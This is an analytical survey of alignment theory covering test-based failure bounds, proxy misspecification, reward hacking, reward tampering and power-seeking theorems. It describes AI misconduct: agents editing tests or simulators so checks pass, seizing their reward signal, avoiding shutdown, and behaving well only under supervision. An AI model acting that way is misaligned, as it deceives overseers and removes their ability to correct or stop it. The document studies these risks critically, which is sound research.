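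Biases can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does show their preference.

These assumptions are harder to justify for AI systems. The equivalent of assuming consistent planning is assuming that a system behaves in use as it does in tests, which is the point in dispute. But people may not need to know a system's aims to judge its safety, because if they knew what it would do in every situation, they could decide whether that was acceptable. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle for an AI learning what people want than for people judging whether an AI is safe.

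### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Evaluators can instead estimate how often a system fails. Suppose it passes 3,000 independent tests, drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. If it failed each test with probability *p*, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.001. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent.

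A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate, the formula *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses for deployment. The system may fail far less often, or never, but 3,000 tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a million uses, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean tests. Even then, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the true rate could exceed the certified one, and regulators have to allow for that.

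The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are slight rewordings of 30 questions, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, which can only put an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the failure rate.

The bound no longer holds if real use differs from the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of uses are of a kind that no test covered, and the system fails in all of them. It will fail 10,000 times in a million uses, despite its clean record. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. Here, a clean record means that the agent never succeeded at any step. Applying that record to real use requires an assumption that the tests themselves don't check. This "transport assumption" is that, whatever has happened so far, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step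 in use than in the tests.

Even if the assumption holds, the meaning of a clean record depends on the task. In one example, an agent fails ten times at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record gives 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts.

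### Evidence beyond behaviour

Evidence can favor one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. A system's internal activity, meaning the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer, may provide such evidence. If two hypotheses predict the same answers but different internal activity, an evaluator who records that activity can tell them apart, as Santos-Grueiro shows.

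A hypothetical detector raises an alarm for 80 per cent of systems with a bad aim and 10 per cent of systems with a good one. An evaluator who is 90 per cent confident that a system's aim is good starts with odds of 9 to 1. If the detector raises no alarm, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, to about 40 to 1, or roughly 98 per cent confidence. However, researchers could measure the detector's accuracy only on systems whose aims they already knew, and it might be less accurate on others.

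Recording internal activity during tests doesn't fully overcome the limit set by the theorem, because two different systems could produce the same outputs and the same internal activity if the part that differs stays inactive. An evaluator with a network's complete weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could in principle find the difference by checking every input, but that is intractable.

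As of 2026, evidence from a model's internals falls well short of a guarantee of alignment. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a shortcut that works only in some settings. Großmann cites monitors that use internal representations to detect misbehaviour, but argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended use.

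Knowing how a system was trained can help, because it changes how plausible each hypothesis is before any test. Anyone who knew that the coin had never moved during training had reason to doubt that the system was pursuing the coin. If the developers had moved it around, they would have had better reason to believe that it was the system's goal. But training, like testing, covers a limited range of situations, so several aims may fit everything the developers rewarded.

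## Objectives that are slightly wrong

Even if developers knew that a system was pursuing exactly the objective they gave it, that objective could be wrong. People can't write down everything they value, so they give the system a measurable proxy. Several theorems show that strongly optimising a proxy can end badly. How badly depends on what people value and how the proxy is wrong.

### What the proxy leaves out

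*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. In its example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The last two are hard to measure, so the proxy covers only the first two. All four compete for users' limited attention. As the system optimises the proxy, the designer's true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

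Their first theorem states that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy score by lowering it a little and spending the freed resources on something the proxy counts, so the state would not be final. The final state may still be acceptable if those minimum values are tolerable.

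The second theorem gives the conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. This is typical when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or costs more, than the one before.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The model's further premises are that the proxy never changes and gives the omitted attributes no weight, that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others, and that the robot keeps raising the proxy until it reaches its maximum.

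### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a robot divides 100 units between *a* and *b*, and its proxy counts only *a*. The table shows the true value of four divisions under two assumptions about what people want:

| *a* | *b* | True value if ln *a* + ln *b* | True value if √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 0 | No lower limit | 10 |

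With logarithms, every halving of *b* lowers utility by about 0.7, however little is left, so the loss has no limit. With square roots, utility never falls below 10, and the best possible is 14.1. Both functions have diminishing returns, but they differ in how bad it is to have no *b* at all, which is the subject of the second condition. Logarithms might suit breathable air, and square roots might suit variety in films. The theorem doesn't establish which function describes the things a real proxy omits.

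The same proxy can be useful for a while. If the robot starts with 10 units of *a* and 90 of *b*, the logarithmic value is 6.8. It rises to 7.8 at an even split, falls back to 6.8 at 90 units of *a* and 10 of *b*, and then keeps falling.

A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail. A proxy of 1.01*a* + *b* has relative weights that are only 1 per cent off, yet maximising it puts all 100 units into *a*. The weights in 0.9 ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b* are much further off, but maximising it gives a 90/10 split because the logarithms reflect people's need for some of both.

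### Remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the collapse, provided that returns diminish smoothly. In one, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has told it about.

Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't guarantee a benefit, because a wasteful robot could wreck an omitted attribute at once for almost no gain. The person is sure to benefit only if the robot wastes nothing, it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Someone who starts at 10/90 would ask for more *a* and stop the robot at 50/50. Combining the two remedies leads to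 the best feasible state, but requires the assumptions of both. The robot must also let the person change its objective, which is a separate problem.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and act cautiously in situations the designer didn't have in mind.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

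A proxy would be safe to optimise if improving it could never make things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward function, and unhackable otherwise.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. Small changes in the rooms' true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy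 wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

It also fails if policies can be random. When every room is worth 1 and the proxy omits the kitchen, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.5 and do nothing else, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward function does, or if either function is constant. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so. If a policy takes every action some of the time, small changes to it can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows.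 If neither reward function is constant and the two don't rise in the same direction, some shift raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other.

Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't help, but considering only a finite list of policies does, because there is then some unhackable proxy that isn't merely a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that this result fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line.

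Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learning process would ever find it. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they also write that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a hackable proxy may do hardly any harm.

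### When small errors stay small

Suppose the proxy is wrong by at most *e* at every step. It can then overrate the policy that scores highest on it by at most *e* per step on average, and underrate the truly best policy by at most *e*, so optimising the proxy loses at most 2*e* of true reward per step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 per step. Such a proxy is probably hackable, but it would pose little danger.

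But this condition is hard to meet, because the error has to be small in every situation the system can reach, including those that no person has ever judged. A low average error on ordinary cases is not enough, since a strong optimiser tends to find the situations where the proxy gives too high a score.

Other results relax the definition. The 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a milder criterion from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it yields less true reward than some reference policy does. The paper proves that its repaired reward functions meet this criterion. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability, but closer to what a developer needs.

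Errors in a system's world model can cause the same harm as errors in its objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on large sets of policies, an imperfect model almost unavoidably ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of this failure cannot occur.

### Means mistaken for ends

If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may wrongly conclude that she likes vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this confusion between reward, which is what a state is worth in itself, and value, which also includes the rewards it leads to. The paper shows that even slight confusion can be disastrous in a world with only three states.

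Suppose an agent spends about 1,000 steps in a common state with reward 0 before it reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of 1,000 and returns it to the start. A full cycle takes about 1,002 steps and gives a total reward of 999, just under 1 per step. Now suppose the proxy assigns the intermediate state 2 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. On the proxy, staying there averages 2 per step, while the cycle averages about 1. The agent therefore stays forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

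The error was only 3 on a scale that runs to 1,000. This is consistent with the bound of 2*e*, which allows a loss of 6 per step. The agent can collect the big reward so rarely that the best and worst policies differ by only about 2 per step. An error can therefore be tiny compared with the largest reward and still be larger than the difference between the best and worst policies.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this confusion. People who compare two short clips may favour the one likely to lead to a better outcome later, but the algorithm treats their choice as a judgment of only what happens in the clips. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward function becomes the value function, apart from a constant.

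The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other environments where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. They cite an agent trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

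### How much designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimate how much information about people's wishes a safe proxy must contain. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and optimises perfectly. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an ignorant agent could meet. For example, a robot with random software falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

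Their lower bound on the information the designer must convey is *D*/*p*, where *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer needs a list of about 1/*p* safe outcomes so that at least one is attainable. If the threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001 after allowing for its spread, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the designer must convey at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

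That is a lot, but it may be achievable. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure for a coding agent, terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Their figure holds only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes terabytes of information.

The theorem's weakest premise is that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows outcomes within known groups to be equally good, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences have far more structure, since anyone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so the bound may greatly overstate what a system that understands people would need.

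They also prove that limited optimisation can be useful. However little information the designer conveys, some proxy leads to better results than no information would, as long as the agent stays close enough to its uninformed behaviour and some of the uninformed policies are really better than others.

### Reward as its own goal

The proxy may also be the reward signal itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can never learn from its observations whether people want what they reward or only want the reward to be sent.

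*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, explains the idea with a magic box. The box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1, and an agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that its reward depends on what the camera sees. It then tries to ensure that the camera sees a 1 forever, and extra energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or human interference.

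This is an argument from assumptions about advanced agents, and not a theorem:

1. The agent thinks of possible sources of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that people intended.
4. The test risks little reward.
5. An agent could in fact gain enough power to secure its reward against everyone.
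6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

The first four assumptions lead only to tampering, and an agent that covers its own camera may be no worse than a broken product. The step to catastrophe needs the last two, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes that conclusion as "subject to two assumptions". It also needs an agent that plans far ahead, because one that cares only about the next hour has little reason to build lasting defenses.

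The third assumption is also open to dispute. A nurse told to bring down a fever wouldn't normally consider cooling the thermometer, because the nurse understands that the job is to treat the patient. A system that has learned from human text might start with a similar expectation about its own task. But understanding what people meant doesn't make a system pursue it, and the expectation would have to survive evidence that cooling the thermometer brings reward. Another objection is that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward.

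Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this problem, including short planning horizons, imitation of humans and risk aversion, but have concerns about each. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same core claim about generalist agents, that they could best maximise reward by seizing control of the reward mechanism.

### Systems trained on human text and feedback

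Language models first learn to predict human text and then usually receive further training on human ratings or on whether they complete tasks. These theorems fit the first stage poorly because imitation training directly scores what a system does. Marklund and colleagues contrast such objectives with the outcome-based ones in their theorem. Yet they say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial training produces, which is too broad.

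Learning from ratings fits better. The learned reward function is almost certainly hackable in the strict sense, and raters do tend to judge where an answer will lead. The proxy can give some attributes no weight even when the model has read about nearly everything people value, because the reward comes from the ratings. If raters can't see that a piece of code will fail next year, its durability is effectively missing from the proxy.

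Complete optimisation is the premise that current practice most clearly violates. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable with some care. They cited experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence that more optimisation is safe.

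Developers also revise their objectives between versions, as the interactive remedy requires, but this helps only if they notice the harm in time. A model deployed with fixed weights no longer explicitly optimises the reward. Marklund and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when such a model is safe.

Agents trained on the results of long tasks come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The paper compares this with recent reports of real coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work. Those agents could change the measure of their own success, which a chatbot that only answers questions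 usually cannot do.

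## Theorems about seeking power

The theorems about seeking power concern what many objectives have in common, whereas the theorems about proxies show how one particular objective can go wrong. If most goals are easier to achieve with more power, people might be able to predict that an AI agent will seek power without knowing its other goals. The proofs compare how many goals favour one choice with how many favour another. Critics doubt that such a count reveals much about the goals real systems will have.

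### The informal thesis

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their purpose. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea, called instrumental convergence, its standard form. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because they are useful for many goals in many situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who have different destinations but almost all need to refuel.

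Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view, a very intelligent machine may not share people's goals, but it would probably seek resources, including the ones people depend on.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most or all of Bostrom's examples are forms of power. He also describes an early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model's world consists of separate regions, and at each step an agent divides its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent gets. The agent can strip a region it doesn't care about for resources to improve one it does care about. Tarsney objects that a result about such a specific world gives only limited support to a thesis about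 a wide range of situations.

### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results for a much broader class of worlds, the finite Markov decision processes. They left the reward function open and asked what the optimal policies for different reward functions have in common. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

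Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward any policy can expect to collect from there. The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10 per cent. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't influence its present state, and the factor in front turns the total into an amount per step.

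Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good receives the shutdown state's reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. An agent that can move at once to either of two states, and stay there, chooses the better one. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the power of the agent's current state is 2/3. With *n* such options, it is *n*/(*n* + 1). Each additional option increases power by less than the one before, and going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001.

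The formula includes no other agents, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in this sense tends to disempower others. The measure also depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power.

### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game *Pac-Man*, which ends when the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Dying is best in two of them, and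 one of the fruits is best in the other four.

A claim such as "surviving is better" holds for most reward functions if every such collection contains at least as many shufflings that favour it as oppose it. "Most" can therefore mean an exact tie. It also isn't a probability, because each shuffling counts equally, however strange it would be as a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shufflings may be more likely than others in practice.

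They prove two basic theorems, which hold at any discount rate:

- **States with more options have more power.** Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, so that they match once someone swaps the labels of certain pairs of states. For most distributions over reward functions, the state with the extra options has at least as much power.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one part contains a copy of the other. For most reward functions, entering the larger part is at least as good.

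Both proofs work by swapping rewards between states. If the larger part is on the right but some reward function makes going left better, the proofs exchange the reward of every state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right. Going right is then better, because everything that made the left attractive is now on the right. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so at least as many favour the right as the left.

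Exact copies are hard to find in irregular environments. The main theorem therefore concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, so the theorem compares the places where it could stay forever, not the routes to them.

The agent therefore tends not to end up in any particular state if it has other places to stay. Designers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. The result isn't specific to shutdown. It also implies that a robot tends not to stay forever at any particular spot in a room, but the robot can pass through that spot and leave, whereas it can't leave shutdown.

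Even in the model, seeking power isn't always optimal. In one example from the paper's appendix, an agent chooses between a state that leads to three final states (power 3/4) and one that leads to only two of them (power 2/3). The lower-power state is the better choice in two-thirds of cases, because going through the higher-power state is a detour unless the third final state is the best.

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems to the real world. They write that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they caution that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

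### Counting final states

Suppose an agent can choose one of four states and will stay there forever. One is shutdown, and the others are three rooms in which it keeps running. If the four rewards are independent random numbers from the same range, each state has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best. The agent therefore prefers shutdown in a quarter of cases and prefers to keep running in the other three quarters.

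If we divide the shutdown state into 12 harmless states that the agent can't leave, there are 15 final states. One of the harmless states is best in 12 cases out of 15, or 80 per cent, so this change makes the agent easy to retire.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on such a replacement. He imagines "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. There it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

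Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, each with a drawback. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but defenders who make it must give up the counting that the argument about shutdown depends on.

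The reply is right about agents. If the 12 harmless states share one random reward, together they are best in only 1 case in 4, as the single shutdown state was. A robot that wants coffee on a desk gets none in any of them, so Dreamland would be no more attractive to it than an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to the three rooms. If the agent doesn't care which room it is in, they share one reward too, and shutdown is best half the time. The objection is therefore to inferring the probability of a choice from the number of states in a model. That inference needs a linking premise about goals, namely that the outcomes open to a running agent differ in ways that agents tend to care about. The premise is plausible in the real world, but someone has to argue for it.

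### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli show that similar results hold even when agents are not optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, whenever it picks from a small set of outcomes, someone could rearrange its settings, such as the values it gives to outcomes, so that it picks from a larger set instead. If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the *Pac-Man* example *n* is 2, because the ghost's value can change places with the cherry's or the apple's, so at least twice as many settings favour survival as do not. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many do.

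The result covers procedures that pick the highest-valued outcome, the lowest-valued outcome, or an outcome at random. The random procedure avoids the ghost two times in three because two of the three endings are fruit. Because the result covers all of these procedures, it doesn't require assuming a perfect AI. But this also makes the technical sense of "seeking power" weak, since a procedure with no goal can qualify.

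The count also depends on whether the settings assign values to an agent's moves or to the outcomes that follow. Suppose a player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the moves are given random values, climbing down has the highest value in only 1 case in 5, so the player usually dies. If the outcomes are given random values instead, the player usually climbs down, because it can reach many more outcomes by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that values only its moves less worrying but also less useful. Applying the argument to an AI system therefore requires the premise that the system chooses for the sake of distant outcomes.

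Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, the video game in which an agent with a learned reward got stuck on a ladder. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room. It wasn't retargetable, because no choice of rewards could have led it elsewhere. A better algorithm can explore the neighbouring rooms, where there is a sword. The agent it trains stays in the first room if the key there is worth more than the sword, and leaves if the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. In 2022 they saw little danger yet, because agents at the time couldn't learn such complex behaviour.

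### Goals that come from training

In the same paper, Turner cautions that the earlier theorem, that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, doesn't show that most agents trained with rewards will want to avoid it. During training, reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the network, and it doesn't follow that the finished network has reward, or whatever earned it, as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore say they use "reward function" loosely when they mean a trained agent's goals. They still expect different rewards to produce different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities, but they call this speculation.

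This correction hits the step from reward functions to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to repair that step. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. They then consider every goal that fits the training, meaning every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their proof has four steps:

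1. After training, the agent reaches a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on.
2. Training placed no constraint on the value of these new states. Anyone can shuffle their values and still have a goal that fits the training.
3. Suppose a goal makes shutdown best. Swap the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can visit again and again. Shutdown pays only once, but the other state pays repeatedly, so the agent now prefers to carry on.
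4. If *n* states can play this role, every goal that favours shutdown is matched by *n* different goals that favour carrying on. Apart from ties, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With three such states, that is at least 3 goals in 4. The more the agent values the distant future, the more such states there can be.

The proof needs several further assumptions. Values can't be negative, since an agent might prefer to stop if every other state were unpleasant. The agent must give enough weight to the future for repeated visits to matter. The new situation must be completely cut off from the training states, and training must not have included shutdown, so the proof doesn't cover a system that developers have trained to accept shutdown. To get from a share of goals to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely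 to produce any goal that fits it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), their result still relies on an idealisation, which now concerns goals that fit the training instead of optimal behaviour.

#### Would slightly different training have produced a different goal?

Thorstad's objection about the "motivational inertness of involution" targets the assumption that every shuffling of an agent's values is a realistic possibility. An involution here is a relabelling that swaps pairs of states, and so shuffles the values the agent assigns to them. An agent might value shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most shufflings of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shufflings matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them, for instance after slightly different training.

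Thorstad thinks this is often false. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't plausible that he could easily have had the reverse values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that far more shufflings of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to have become a criminal.

The example works because his upbringing didn't instil values at random, and training doesn't instil goals at random either. But it doesn't show that training instils good goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training may favour dangerous ones. A system with misaligned goals could behave well while it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high reward, and training would then reinforce the goals that led it to seek that reward. This is an answer to Thorstad, but it is a hypothesis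 that no theorem supports.

Thorstad is more optimistic about systems trained on large amounts of human text. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but one answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

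Joe Carlsmith, who defends the argument from power-seeking, also treats the matter as unsettled. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he expects that systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power by default. But he allows that it may not be very hard to train them not to seek power if developers actively try, and notes that human evolution involved no such effort.

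### From useful power to catastrophic power

Carlsmith's argument runs through a chain of premises to the disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad identifies three claims about power that people tend to run together, although each is much stronger than the one before:

1. *Goal Realization*: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
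3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

#### Whether power is useful

Some versions of Goal Realization are close to trivial. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is useful to have. Free birthday candles are useful too, but we don't conclude from this that a superintelligence will collect them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper argues that the existing accounts it examines can't support dangerous versions of the thesis.

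Tarsney gives the claim more content. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. The agent's utilities are random, with no built-in favouritism between outcomes. An option gives more power if it makes available a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the outcomes. There are several ways to define "wider", and they lead to different predictions about which of two options the agent will take:

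| The more powerful option offers | How often a random agent takes it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Those lotteries with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of the other option's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More than half the time |

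Survival fits the first description fairly well. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it has roughly the options it would have had if destroyed, plus others. Tarsney also answers the charge that the result is trivial. When an option leaves room for improvement in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept at least some small risk to obtain it, so the result predicts more than that agents will take additional options when doing so carries no risk.

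Real choices rarely have this structure, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict, for every random agent, even which option it is more likely to choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves each of the others at about 8 per cent. The first option is better for an agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest perfect (expected utility 1 against 0.92), but the second is better for an agent that finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless (0.25 against 0.11). Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore can't say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts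 its choice.

#### Whether agents would pursue it

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Both examples are objections to the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. One could reply that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

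Gallow then grants that the agent's desires are random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely to be desirable than any other, and that knowing how much the agent wants one outcome tells us nothing about how much it wants any other. From these assumptions, he proves that for any two actions in a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

Gallow's result about pairs is compatible with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and it does not refute instrumental convergence. In the example with four final states, shutdown is better than a given room half the time, but it is the best of the four only a quarter of the time. Similarly, a given plan that begins with gathering resources may have no better than an even chance of beating a given plan that doesn't. But if far more of the available plans begin with gathering resources, the best plan probably does too.

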